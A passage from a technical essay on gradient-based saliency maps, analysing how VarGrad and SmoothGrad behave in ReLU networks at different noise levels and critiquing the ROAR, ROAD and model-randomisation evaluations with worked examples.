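Adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x_1)$ to a linear score changes the score by at most 0.001. But the slope with respect to $x_1$ now varies by up to 10 on either side of its original value, and the second derivative reaches 100,000. At a noise level of $\sigma = 0.2$, VarGrad for $x_1$ rises from 0 to 50. SmoothGrad hardly changes, because it depends only on the score's values at the noisy copies of the input. If two scores never differ by more than $\delta$, their SmoothGrad values differ by at most about $0.8\,\delta/\sigma$, which is 0.004 here.

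The usual smooth substitute for a ReLU is the softplus function:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(m) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta m}\right)$$

A larger $\beta$ brings softplus closer to ReLU, and at $\beta = 100$ the two never differ by more than 0.007. But the second derivative of softplus is then 25 at the switching point and about $4 \times 10^{-42}$ one unit away. Increasing $\beta$ concentrates the curvature in a taller, narrower spike, which the derivatives at a typical image don't reveal. Theorem 2 bounds the remainder using the largest high-order derivative anywhere in the region that the noise covers. When that region includes a switching point, the bound grows as a power of $\beta$, so the guarantee weakens as softplus gets closer to ReLU.

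Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019). They searched for tiny changes to an image that would turn its saliency map into a chosen target while leaving the classifier's output almost unchanged. The search needed second derivatives, which vanish for ReLU networks, so they ran it on softplus versions and then tested the altered images on the original networks. With large $\beta$, the gradient maps of the two versions agreed well. However, the bound they proved on the size of the Hessian grows in proportion to $\beta$, so the first derivatives can converge even as the bound on the second derivatives becomes arbitrarily large.

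### One ReLU unit, solved exactly

A single unit is simple enough to need no series. Let the class score be

$$f(x) = v\,\max(0,\ w\cdot x + b)$$

and call $m = w \cdot x + b$ the margin, which is positive when the unit is on. Noise adds $w \cdot \varepsilon$ to the margin, a normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma\lVert w\rVert$. The gradient at pixel $i$ is $vw_i$ when the unit is on and zero when it is off. The chance that it is on at a noisy copy is

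$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The gradient is therefore $vw_i$ times a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability $p$. The mean of such a flip is $p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, which gives

$$\mathrm{SG}_i = v\,w_i\,p, \qquad \mathrm{VG}_i = v^2w_i^2\,p(1-p)$$

The next table uses $v = 1$, $w = (3, 4)$ and a margin of 1.

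| Noise level $\sigma$ | $p$ | SmoothGrad | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.99997 | (3.00, 4.00) | (0.0003, 0.0005) |
| 0.1 | 0.977 | (2.93, 3.91) | (0.20, 0.36) |
| 0.2 | 0.841 | (2.52, 3.37) | (1.20, 2.14) |
| 0.5 | 0.655 | (1.97, 2.62) | (2.03, 3.61) |
| 1.0 | 0.579 | (1.74, 2.32) | (2.19, 3.90) |

For a smooth score and small noise, halving the noise level divides VarGrad by four. Here, lowering the noise level from 0.2 to 0.1 divides VarGrad by six, and lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 divides VarGrad by about 700. At 0.05, only about one noisy copy in 32,000 switches the unit off, so 99.8% of runs with 50 copies would return a map of exact zeros.

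VarGrad is the same for a margin of $-1$ as for a margin of 1, because swapping $p$ and $1-p$ leaves $p(1-p)$ unchanged. At a margin of $-1$, however, the unit is off and the gradient is zero for every pixel. When the unit is on, VarGrad equals the squared gradient times $p(1-p)$, so both maps rank the pixels identically, as they do for any score that depends on one weighted sum. In a network with many units, the rankings can differ because the gradient adds up the contributions of all the units that are on, while VarGrad depends only on those that the noise can switch. A pixel connected only to units that stay on under the noise can have a large gradient and no variance.

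Replacing the ReLU with softplus doesn't rescue the Hessian-row formula. The following values are for pixel 1 with $\beta = 10$ and $\sigma = 0.2$:

| Margin | Hessian-row formula | VarGrad, softplus unit | VarGrad, ReLU unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000002 | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 0 | 56 | 1.9 | 2.25 |

The two units have similar VarGrad scores. The formula uses only the curvature at the image, so its estimate is far too low when the image is away from the switching point and far too high when the image is on it.

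### How the variance grows with the noise

Margins vary from image to image, so it helps to add up VarGrad over all of them. The integral of $\Phi(t)(1-\Phi(t))$ over all $t$ is $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, which gives

$$\int \mathrm{VG}_i\,dm = \frac{v^2w_i^2\lVert w\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\sigma$$

The total variance grows in proportion to $\sigma$, whereas for a smooth function and small noise it grows as $\sigma^2$. Halving the noise halves the range of margins at which the unit is likely to switch, but leaves the size of the jump unchanged. With a smooth function, every image keeps some variance, and the variance of each shrinks as the noise is reduced.

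An original calculation extends this result to one hidden layer with many units. Let unit $k$ have weights $w_k$ and output weight $v_k$, and suppose that the margins are independent and spread evenly, with density $\rho$, over a range much wider than the noise. The average of VarGrad over the margins is then approximately

$$\frac{\rho\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\sum_k v_k^2w_{ki}^2\lVert w_k\rVert + \sigma^2\sum_j \bar{H}_{ij}^2, \qquad \bar{H}_{ij} = \rho\sum_k v_kw_{ki}w_{kj}$$

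The first part comes from units switching one at a time. The second comes from pairs of units that tend to switch together. It has the form of the Hessian-row formula, where $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature that the many small bends produce.

This partly supports Seo and colleagues' reply. If the noise crosses many boundaries and their effects add up in the same direction, a ReLU network behaves like a smooth function and VarGrad grows as $\sigma^2$. If the effects point in unrelated directions, the second part stays small and the jumps dominate. However, the relevant smooth function is the network seen at the scale of the noise, so its curvature can't be computed from derivatives at the image.

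We can get that curvature from the blurred score, whose gradient is SmoothGrad. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) also shows this for arbitrary networks. The blurred score is smooth even when the network is not, so the exact expansion of the variance still works for ReLU networks if we replace each averaged derivative of the gradient with the corresponding derivative of SmoothGrad. For the single unit, the expansion's first term is $v^2w_i^2$ times the square of the standard normal density at $m/(\sigma\lVert w\rVert)$. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and a margin of 1, this term is 0.53 for pixel 1, or 44% of the exact variance of 1.20.

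Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a single ReLU unit, the average gradient equals the gradient of a softplus unit if the noise in the margin follows a particular bell-shaped distribution close to the normal. Their proof covers only one layer, but they found that averaging gradients over noise and replacing ReLU with softplus gave visually similar maps for deeper networks. Under the same noise, VarGrad for the single unit is $v^2w_i^2/\beta$ times the second derivative of softplus at the margin. It is therefore proportional to the smoothed unit's curvature, whereas the Hessian-row formula makes it proportional to the square of the curvature.

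### What the map measures at different noise levels

When the noise is too small to switch any ReLU unit, the VarGrad map of a logit is zero, and the map of a probability reflects only the curvature of the softmax. In a real network, the noise may have to be extremely small for this to hold. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the first layer of ResNet-50 alone has 802,816 ReLU units, so noise that switched only one in a thousand would switch about 800.

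Smilkov and colleagues found that derivatives fluctuated between an image and a slightly noisy copy, which suggests that ReLU units begin switching on or off at low noise levels. They plotted each derivative as a fraction of the largest one in the image, so a change in the softmax that scaled every derivative equally would not have shown up. Much of the fluctuation therefore probably came from switching units.

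With more noise, some copies of the input land in the region of another class. This matters for a probability, which changes fastest near the decision boundary and is nearly flat where the classifier is confident. It has no special importance for a logit, because the boundary is where two logits are equal and neither logit's slope has to change there.

Logistic regression separates the two cases because its logit is linear, so the logit's VarGrad is zero everywhere. The table below shows VarGrad for the probability when the logit is 5 (a probability of 0.993). The first column is the standard deviation of the noise in the logit, $\sigma\lVert w\rVert$.

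| Noise in the logit | Copies that change class | VarGrad divided by $w_i^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost none | 0.0000004 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.0021 |
| 5 | 16% | 0.0057 |
| 30 | 43% | 0.0020 |

VarGrad is largest when the noise is about as large as the distance to the decision boundary. With less noise, few copies reach the steep part of the curve, and with much more, most copies land in the flat regions on either side of it.

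The noise level can also change which pixel ranks first. Consider the score

$$\max(0,\ x_1 + 0.05) + 3\max(0,\ x_2 + 0.5)$$

at the point $(0, 0)$. At $\sigma = 0.05$, VarGrad is 0.13 for $x_1$ and practically zero for $x_2$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, it is 0.25 for $x_1$ and 1.20 for $x_2$. The first unit is close to switching but has a small effect, while the second needs more noise and has a larger one. Sarpong and Commey describe the noise level in SmoothGrad as a trade-off between locality and stability. In VarGrad it also determines which of the network's boundaries count.

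### Noise levels in use

A noise level is hard to interpret without the range of pixel values. Seo and colleagues used a noise level of 0.025 for their example maps but didn't state the range, while Smilkov and colleagues recommended 10% to 20% of the range. The table compares these noise levels on four common pixel scales.

| Pixel values | 0.025 as a share of the range | Noise level equal to 10–20% of the range |
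|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2.5% | 0.1–0.2 |
| −1 to 1 | 1.25% | 0.2–0.4 |
| Standard ImageNet normalisation | 0.5% | 0.48–0.95 |
| 0 to 255 | 0.01% | 25.5–51 |

On any of these scales, Seo and colleagues used at most a quarter of the recommended minimum noise. Small noise suits their theorem, but their example maps may reflect different features of the network from maps made at the recommended level. The scale also matters when judging Captum's default of 1.0, which is only 21% of the range after ImageNet normalisation.

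Some researchers set the noise separately for each image. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) bases the noise for SmoothGrad and VarGrad on the image's highest and lowest values. If the noise level $\sigma$ is 10% of the range between them, an image with values from 0.2 to 0.6 gets 0.04, while one with values from 0 to 1 gets 0.1. That difference alone would make the second image's VarGrad scores 2.5 times as large as the first's if scores grow as $\sigma$, or 6.25 times as large if they grow as $\sigma^2$.

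Recent advice remains close to the original. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which traces a prediction to pixels in the training images, uses SmoothGrad with noise of 5% to 20% of the range and about 50 copies. That choice is again based partly on how the maps look.

Large noise also pushes some pixel values outside the valid range, where no real image has them. *AdaptGrad* (2024) puts the proportion of such values at about 12.6% when the noise level is 20% of the range, and proposes adapting the sampling to reduce it. For a black pixel the proportion is about half, since any negative noise value pushes it below the minimum. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) chooses the width of the noise so that samples stay within the valid range with a set level of confidence. These rules keep the noisy copies realistic, but they don't determine which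 switching boundaries a variance map should include.

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, tried to derive the noise level from the network. They treat the class score as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Taking the gradient amplifies the high frequencies, and on their account adding noise suppresses them, so SmoothGrad-Squared picks out a band of frequencies that depends on $\sigma$. Their maps for ResNet-50 change markedly with the settings, and they prove within their framework that such maps can contradict each other. As a remedy, they propose using the noise level at which the band best matches the frequencies in the classifier.

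The formula behind this account appears to be wrong for SmoothGrad-Squared. As printed, it gives the mean squared gradient around an image $x$, but its right-hand side doesn't depend on $x$. One ripple shows the problem. If the gradient is $\sin(\omega x)$, its mean square over the noisy copies is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[1 - e^{-2\sigma^2\omega^2}\cos(2\omega x)\right]$$

which approaches 0.5, not zero, as the noise grows. Noise removes fast ripples from SmoothGrad, where positive and negative values cancel, but squaring prevents that cancellation. Averaged over all positions, VarGrad for the same ripple is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2})$, which increases with both the noise and the frequency. The observation that maps change with the noise level stands, but the proposed rule for choosing it lacks the justification that the formula was meant to provide.

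### The decision-boundary hypothesis

Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, give a different reason for using large noise. They suggest that SmoothGrad works best with 10% to 20% noise because that is enough to move the image across the decision boundary. The average would then include gradients from the steepest part of the likelihood, where the evidence for a class is easiest to detect. This led them to NoiseGrad, which keeps the image fixed and instead moves the decision boundary by adding noise to the network's weights.

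They offer little direct evidence. They report that noise of 10% to 20% causes a significant drop in classification accuracy, but give no figures. They also found that 20% noise gave the best SmoothGrad maps in most of their experiments, but a simpler explanation, that more noise smooths more, fits this result equally well.

The pixel scale complicates even this finding. Their stated rule is 20% of the pixel range, but the noise level they list for ImageNet, 0.4758, is about 10% of it. The range is about 4.758 under the standard normalisation.

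The more detailed evidence concerns noise in the weights. Bykov and colleagues placed handwritten digits on unrelated photographs, so that only the digit indicated the class, and measured how well the maps located it. Across several networks, increasing the noise improved the maps until accuracy had fallen by about 5% of the gap between its original level and chance. Further noise made them worse. For a ten-class network with 98.5% accuracy, such as their ResNet-9, that means a fall to about 94%, so most of the noisy networks' predictions were still correct at the best setting. The result fits the idea that getting close to the boundary helps, but it doesn't show that crossing it is necessary, and it provides little direct evidence about noise in the image.

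With noise levels set by their rules, SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad both had an average score of 0.83 for localising the digit on this dataset, compared with 0.73 for the plain gradient. They improved faithfulness much less, from 0.34 for the plain gradient to 0.35 for SmoothGrad and 0.36 for NoiseGrad.

Bykov and colleagues did not test VarGrad in these comparisons, but their hypothesis gives a sharper prediction for VarGrad than for SmoothGrad. If the decision boundary is what matters, the VarGrad map of a probability should change substantially once noisy copies start to change class, as in the logistic example, but the map of the logit need not. In one of their illustrations, which uses a small ReLU network with two inputs, SmoothGrad was constant in areas where all the plain gradients were equal. VarGrad would be zero there as long as the noise stayed within the area.

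### An experiment that could decide the matter

The competing accounts make different predictions about how the maps change with the noise, so an experiment comparing a ReLU classifier with a version that has smooth units could distinguish between them. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained such pairs in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, blurring the ReLU function with a Gaussian and keeping the rest of the architecture the same. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, the gradient maps became more finely textured as the units approached an ordinary ReLU. This makes ReLU's sharp bends a likely cause of noisy gradients, but they measured variation across the map, not across noisy copies of the input.

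The experiment would compute VarGrad for the logit and the probability of the same class at noise levels from 0.01% to 50% of the pixel range. At each level, it would also record how many units switch and how many noisy copies change class. Reusing the same noise images, scaled up or down, would reduce chance differences between levels. Several hundred copies per image would be sensible, because rare switches make the variance hard to estimate.

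- **If softmax curvature dominates**, the logit maps will be nearly blank, and the probability maps will match the Hessian-row formula and grow as $\sigma^2$.
- **If isolated unit switches dominate**, the logit maps will have clear structure, and their average over many images will grow roughly as $\sigma$. In the smooth network, the average will grow as $\sigma^2$ once the noise is small enough.
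- **If decision boundaries dominate**, the probability maps will change most at the noise levels where copies begin to change class, and the logit maps will not change in step.

The results should include the median over images as well as the average, because a few images very close to a boundary could produce most of the average at low noise.

The same runs could be used to compute the missing rank correlation between VarGrad and the squared gradient at the original image, at each noise level and separately for logits and probabilities. A correlation near zero at the usual noise levels would support Seo and colleagues' claim that the two maps are unrelated. A high correlation would mean that the maps are related in trained networks.

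## Whether removing pixels and retraining measures explanation

VarGrad's good results on ROAR are evidence of faithfulness only if the test measures what the original classifier uses. This is open to question because ROAR uses the original classifier only to produce the saliency maps, and then measures the accuracy of new classifiers trained on the altered images.

### The retrained classifier is a different model

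*GANMEX* (2020), which concerns explanations of why a classifier chose one class over another, objects that ROAR scores a series of retrained models. ROAR therefore indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, whereas a test without retraining measures one particular model.

Hooker and colleagues anticipated the objection. They argue that a fall in accuracy still very likely means that the deleted pixels were informative to the original model, and that redundancy should produce a sharp fall once enough pixels are gone. The test also works as intended when the pixels carry information that the model can't use. For example, a linear model can't use a feature whose relation to the label is nonlinear, and neither can a retrained copy of it.

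VarGrad's results depend on the claim about falling accuracy, but a fall in the retrained classifier's accuracy shows only that the deleted pixels carried information, not that the original classifier had learned to use it. Suppose the original classifier uses only the beak to identify birds. Deleting the pixels marked by a map of the whole bird would lower the retrained classifier's accuracy more than deleting those marked by a map of the beak, even though the beak map correctly shows what the original classifier uses.

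Redundancy can also lower the scores of the explanations that users most need. If a classifier recognises animals only by a watermark, a faithful map marks the watermark. Once the watermark is removed, the new classifier learns to recognise the animals themselves, so accuracy stays high and the map gets a poor score.

Hooker and colleagues' synthetic test, in which only four of 16 features carry a signal, shows a related problem. They generated the features by

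$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

where $z$ is the signal, $\eta$ is the shared disturbance, and $\epsilon$ is separate noise for each feature. The label is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the vector $a$ is zero except in its first four entries.

ROAR correctly found those four features, but they are not the only ones the model uses. The weights of the linear model, fitted by least squares, are proportional to

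$$a - \frac{a\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2 + 0.01}\,d$$

which is generally nonzero for all 16 features, so the model does use the other 12 to cancel the disturbance. In an original calculation with typical values ($\lVert a\rVert^2 = 4$, $\lVert d\rVert^2 = 16$ with a quarter of it in the first four entries, and $a \cdot d = 2$), the full model is right about 85% of the time. Deleting the 12 features reduces this to 58%, and retraining brings it back to 83%. The original model depends heavily on features that ROAR treats as nearly worthless.

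Hooker and colleagues exclude models that don't use some of their inputs, such as decision stumps, which use very few features. For these they recommend recomputing the saliency maps after each retraining. They consider this unnecessary for deep networks because every input can contribute to the prediction. But an input may still have almost no effect in a particular trained network, as in the beak and watermark examples.

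### Redundancy rewards compact masks

Suppose an image has eight pixels in four pairs. Both pixels in a pair show the result of the same coin flip, each pair has a separate flip, and the four results together determine which of 16 classes the image belongs to. Deleting one pixel from each pair loses no information, because the other pixel shows the same result. Deleting two pairs also removes four pixels, but it loses half the information, and the best possible accuracy falls from 100% to 25%.

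Suppose the original classifier uses only the first pixel of each pair. A faithful map ranks those four pixels highest. The table gives the best accuracy a retrained classifier could reach under three rankings.

| Pixels deleted | First pixel of each pair, then the second | Pair by pair | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 93% |
| 4 | 100% | 25% | 59% |
| 6 | 25% | 12.5% | 23% |

The faithful ranking does worse than random at every level shown, while two of the top four pixels in the winning ranking are ones the classifier ignores. A result worse than random, such as the plain gradient's in ROAR, therefore does not rule out a faithful map. If the classifier gave equal weight to both pixels in a pair, all eight would be equally important, and the score would depend on how the map broke ties.

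Testing several levels of deletion, as Hooker and colleagues recommend, reveals the redundancy here, because accuracy under the faithful ranking drops sharply after the fourth deletion. In their ImageNet results, however, accuracy is still 66.75% after 90% of the pixels are removed by the plain gradient's ranking. If a sharp drop exists, it lies beyond the largest deletion they tested.

Neighbouring pixels in photographs have nearly the same values. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured a correlation of 0.89 between direct neighbours and 0.82 between diagonal ones on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Removing scattered pixels therefore leaves good substitutes nearby, whereas removing a compact block also removes many of the substitutes.

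This could explain VarGrad's advantage, since Hooker and colleagues observed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared seem to delete whole objects, while the other methods delete pixels spread more widely. They based this on example images and did not measure compactness. Their controls don't test the effect of compactness either, because random pixels are scattered and a Sobel filter selects thin edges. They would also have needed a control that deletes a compact region chosen without using the classifier.

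### A random block does very well

Song, Cha and Seo (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop) ran such a control in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, they compared deleting random pixels with deleting a single random rectangle of the same area. The table shows their accuracies in per cent. For comparison, the last column gives the points that VarGrad, applied to the plain gradient, gained over random pixels on Birdsnap, the bird dataset that Hooker and colleagues used.

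| Pixels deleted | Random pixels | Random block | Block's gain | VarGrad's gain on Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 | 9.70 | 18.40 |
| 30% | 72.69 | 43.84 | 28.85 | 18.61 |
| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 | 42.84 | 17.86 |
| 70% | 67.72 | 17.05 | 50.67 | 21.61 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 | 56.62 | 28.89 |

A rectangle placed without using the classifier or the image beats random pixels by up to 57 points. This result is only roughly comparable with VarGrad's, because the datasets differ and Song and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet. But it shows that a map can beat random pixels by a wide margin without containing any information about the classifier.

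From 50% deletion onwards, the block benefits from its position as well as its shape, so it does not test compactness alone. A rectangle that covers at least half of an image always includes the centre, where photographers usually put the bird, and one that covers 90% always includes the central 80% in each direction.

VarGrad's result is harder to explain away at 10% deletion, where its gain on Birdsnap is nearly twice the block's gain on CUB-200. But this evidence comes from one dataset, and at the same deletion level VarGrad's gain over random pixels is only 3.4 points on ImageNet and 1.1 on Food 101.

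### Blurring a map usually improves its score

Song and colleagues also blurred existing saliency maps before ranking the pixels. They used either a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of one pixel or a maximum filter, which replaces each score with the highest score in a 3-by-3 neighbourhood. Neither filter looks at the image or the classifier, so neither can add information about the classifier. In information theory this is the data processing inequality:

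$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. $X$ is the image, $A$ is the original map, $\tilde{A}$ is the blurred map, and $Z$ stands for the classifier and the choice of saliency method.

Yet blurring usually improved the ROAR score. The comparison covered 81 cases, from three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of deletion. The Gaussian filter lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of them and the maximum filter in 74.

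A two-pixel example from the same paper shows that a map can score better after losing all its information about the classifier. The label equals the first pixel, and the second is irrelevant. The original map points to either pixel with equal probability, depending on $Z$, and deleting the top-ranked pixel leaves an average accuracy of 75%. A processed map that always points to the first pixel correctly identifies what determines the label but reveals nothing about $Z$ or the classifier. Deleting the pixel it ranks first reduces accuracy to 50%, which is chance.

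The blurring experiment is weaker evidence against ROAR than this example, because processing can make information easier to use without adding any. For instance, averaging repeated measurements of a length adds nothing to the data but gives a better estimate. Squaring a saliency map discards the sign of each value, but it improved ROAR scores, which makes sense if the size of a gradient matters more than its sign. Blurring might likewise suppress errors in a noisy map. This explanation cannot apply to the random block, which contains no information about the classifier.

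Song and colleagues then measured how fragmented the masks from each method were, including VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared. They used total variation, which is higher when deleted and kept pixels alternate more often. Without blurring, differences in total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the level of deletion. This is a correlation, and a method that correctly found whole objects would also produce unfragmented masks. They recommend keeping the test and publishing total variation alongside ROAR scores.

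Others had suspected the same bias. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR test on CIFAR-10 in which two methods with smooth maps performed slightly better than the paper's proposed method. After its maps were smoothed, the proposed method performed as well as the other two.

### The shape of the hole can reveal the class

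One class might have an object on the left of the image and another class an object on the right. A good saliency map marks the object, so ROAR replaces the object with a flat patch of the average colour. The retrained classifier can then predict the class from the position of the patch. The good map gets a bad score because accuracy stays high.

Rong and colleagues, who use this example, call the effect class information leakage. They separate it from the information in the remaining pixels with an identity:

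$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

$C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image. The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information about the class from the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information about the class from the mask alone. The third offsets the second if the mask is hard to detect in the altered image. When every deleted pixel has the same colour, the mask is easy to detect and the third term is close to zero, so the retrained classifier can use nearly all the class information in the mask.

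To measure the leak, they trained a ResNet-18 classifier on the masks alone. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, compared with about 85% for the same architecture on complete images.

If a mask's shape leaks class information, the retrained accuracy rises and the saliency map looks worse in the deletion test, so a leak can't explain VarGrad's success. With 90% of pixels deleted on ImageNet, the classifier retrained on VarGrad's masks reached only 10.41% accuracy, so their shape can't have revealed much about the class. But a leak could explain part of SmoothGrad's failure. Random masks contain no class information, which gives the random control an advantage over any method whose masks do. Leakage may therefore inflate VarGrad's lead over SmoothGrad, though not its lead over random pixels.

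### How hiding the mask changed the ranking

Rong and colleagues made the deleted pixels harder to detect by replacing each with a weighted average of its neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. When neighbours are also missing, the program solves for all the missing values together. It then adds a little random noise. For SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, with 30% of pixels deleted, this replacement method lowered the accuracy after retraining from 75.62% to 67.28%.

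The new fill reversed much of the ranking. These are the CIFAR-10 results for Integrated Gradients and its three aggregates, with retraining and up to half the pixels deleted:

| Rank | Deleted pixels set to the mean | Deleted pixels filled from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated Gradients alone | SmoothGrad |
| 2 | VarGrad | Integrated Gradients alone |
| 3 | SmoothGrad-Squared | SmoothGrad-Squared |
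| 4 | SmoothGrad | VarGrad |

VarGrad fell from second place to last, and SmoothGrad rose from last to first. Even with the original fill, Integrated Gradients on its own beat VarGrad, whereas Hooker and colleagues found the opposite on three collections of larger photographs. VarGrad's advantage may therefore not extend to images as small as those in CIFAR-10. Rong and colleagues did not test VarGrad applied to the plain gradient. Their assessment of VarGrad applied to Guided Backprop is unclear, because they list it among the best methods in the deletion test and then describe it as performing badly.

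The main argument offered for the neighbour-based fill is consistency. Deleting the highest-ranked pixels first should favour the same methods as deleting the lowest-ranked first. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between these two tests was −0.01 with the mean colour as the fill and 0.61 with the neighbour-based fill.

Two of their other results weaken the argument. They also tried filling the gaps with a generative network, which hid the mask even better. If leakage caused the inconsistency, this fill should have given the highest correlation, but it gave only 0.32. The network sometimes generates new features, which may explain the low correlation. On Food 101, the correlation with the neighbour-based fill was only 0.26, up from −0.26 with the mean colour.

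Hiding the mask also makes the altered images look more natural, so Rong and colleagues proposed skipping retraining. Their benchmark, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), runs the original classifier on the filled images. On CIFAR-10, its ranking of methods in the deletion test had a correlation of 0.84 with the ranking after retraining, and evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes. ROAD avoids the first objection to ROAR because it tests the classifier that produced the maps. On Food 101, however, the rankings from its two deletion orders had a correlation of −0.03, compared with 0.32 when removed pixels were filled with the mean colour, also without retraining. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' accuracies on this dataset were so close that small differences could change the ranking.

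ROAD does not remove the preference for compact masks. When Song and colleagues repeated their blurring experiment with ROAD, the Gaussian filter improved the score in 78 of 81 cases and the maximum filter in 76. Filling pixels from their neighbours might even strengthen the preference, because it can restore an isolated pixel almost exactly but has few known pixels nearby to use in the middle of a large hole.

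### Tests that change the masks or the deletion

Another way to stop leakage is to train on masks that don't depend on the saliency map. Eval-X, as Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, trains a classifier on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of removal, then uses that classifier to score the saliency maps. Because the training masks are random, the classifier can't learn to associate a mask's shape with a class. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) takes a similar approach with patches, choosing the masks independently of the image and its label, and aligns the training and test images exactly.

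Park and colleagues object to deleting pixels at all. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and by a negligible amount in the third. One saliency map scores the pixels (1, 2, 0) and another scores them (2, 1, 0). The first map matches the difference between the images, but both maps get the same ROAR score, because the images remain distinguishable until both of the first two pixels are removed.

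Park and colleagues' alternative, GOAR, treats the map as a direction along which to move the image. It subtracts the map from the image, adds a little noise, and turns the result back into a realistic image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. A new classifier then trains on these images. GOAR counts every image that the classifier has misclassified at any step so far, because moving an image further can make it recognisable again. They compared six methods, including the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, but not VarGrad or SmoothGrad-Squared.

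GOAR would be a poor test of a variance map because the map has no sign. If the class score is a curved function of $x_1 - x_2$, the gradient points along $(1, -1)$ or its opposite, while VarGrad is proportional to $(1, 1)$. Subtracting the VarGrad map changes both inputs equally, which leaves $x_1 - x_2$, and therefore the score, unchanged. The map would fail the test even though it correctly gives the two inputs equal importance.

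### What a good score establishes about a variance map

Low accuracy in ROAR shows that the deleted pixels contained information about the class that a new classifier could not recover from the rest of the image. For VarGrad on large photographs, this is good evidence that the map covers the object. But a person who outlined every bird by hand, without seeing the classifier, would probably get a good score too, so the score alone can't distinguish a map that explains the classifier from one that finds objects.

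It also does not establish that the variance is responsible. Exchanging masks between images would help to separate the possible causes. If each image received the VarGrad mask of another image from the same class, the masks would still be compact, in their usual position and carry any class information in their shape, but they would no longer fit the image. The difference in accuracy between the original and exchanged masks would show how much the fit matters. Exchanging masks between classes as well would remove the class information.

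Even a large difference would show only that the masks depend on the content of each image, as the hand-drawn outlines do. A map that explains a classifier must also change when the classifier changes, and ROAR does not test this because it keeps the classifier that produces the maps fixed.

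## Whether variance maps depend on what the model has learned

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a saliency map reflects what a classifier has learned. Both keep the image fixed and change the classifier. A map that stays the same after the classifier has lost what it learned can't be explaining that learning.

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random values, starting with the output layer and adding the next layer down at each step until no learned weights remain. The map is recomputed after each step. A second version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images, trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of them right, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Since shuffled labels have no connection to the images, the new network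 can only memorise them, and its accuracy on new images is no better than chance.

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity between maps:

- **Rank correlation**, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels.
- **Rank correlation of absolute values**, which ignores the signs.
- **SSIM** (structural similarity index), which compares the means, variances and covariance of the scores in small windows.
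- **HOG correlation**, which compares the directions of edges in the two maps.

All four were close to zero when they compared gradient maps with random noise, averaged over 50 ImageNet images.

### What the tests found

The networks were Inception v3 on ImageNet, which they randomised in 17 stages, and smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
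| Gradient | map changes | map changes |
| SmoothGrad | not singled out in the text | map changes |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes and breaks up |
| Guided Backprop | map barely changes | map still marks most of the digit |
| Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input | signs change, outline of the image remains | signs change, outline of the image remains |
| VarGrad | pictured, no result stated | no result stated |

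In the workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues reported that the plain gradient's rank correlation fell at first but then stayed remarkably steady as they randomised the middle of Inception v3. They proposed that explanations mostly reflect low-level features, which a network's architecture produces even with random weights. The later, longer paper, however, counts the gradient among the methods that pass.

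Adebayo and colleagues also corrected their result for Guided Backprop. In an earlier version of the paper, they called it completely invariant to the weights, but randomising the lower layers does distort its maps. It remains insensitive to the higher layers.

An appendix figure shows VarGrad's maps, labelled VG, for a convolutional network on MNIST as the network's layers are randomised. Neither paper's text gives a similarity score for VarGrad or says whether it passed the randomisation test. A conference reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues remarked that the supplement had added these maps without explanation. The pictures are weak evidence in either direction, since the paper mainly warns against judging maps by eye.

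### What the definition of VarGrad implies

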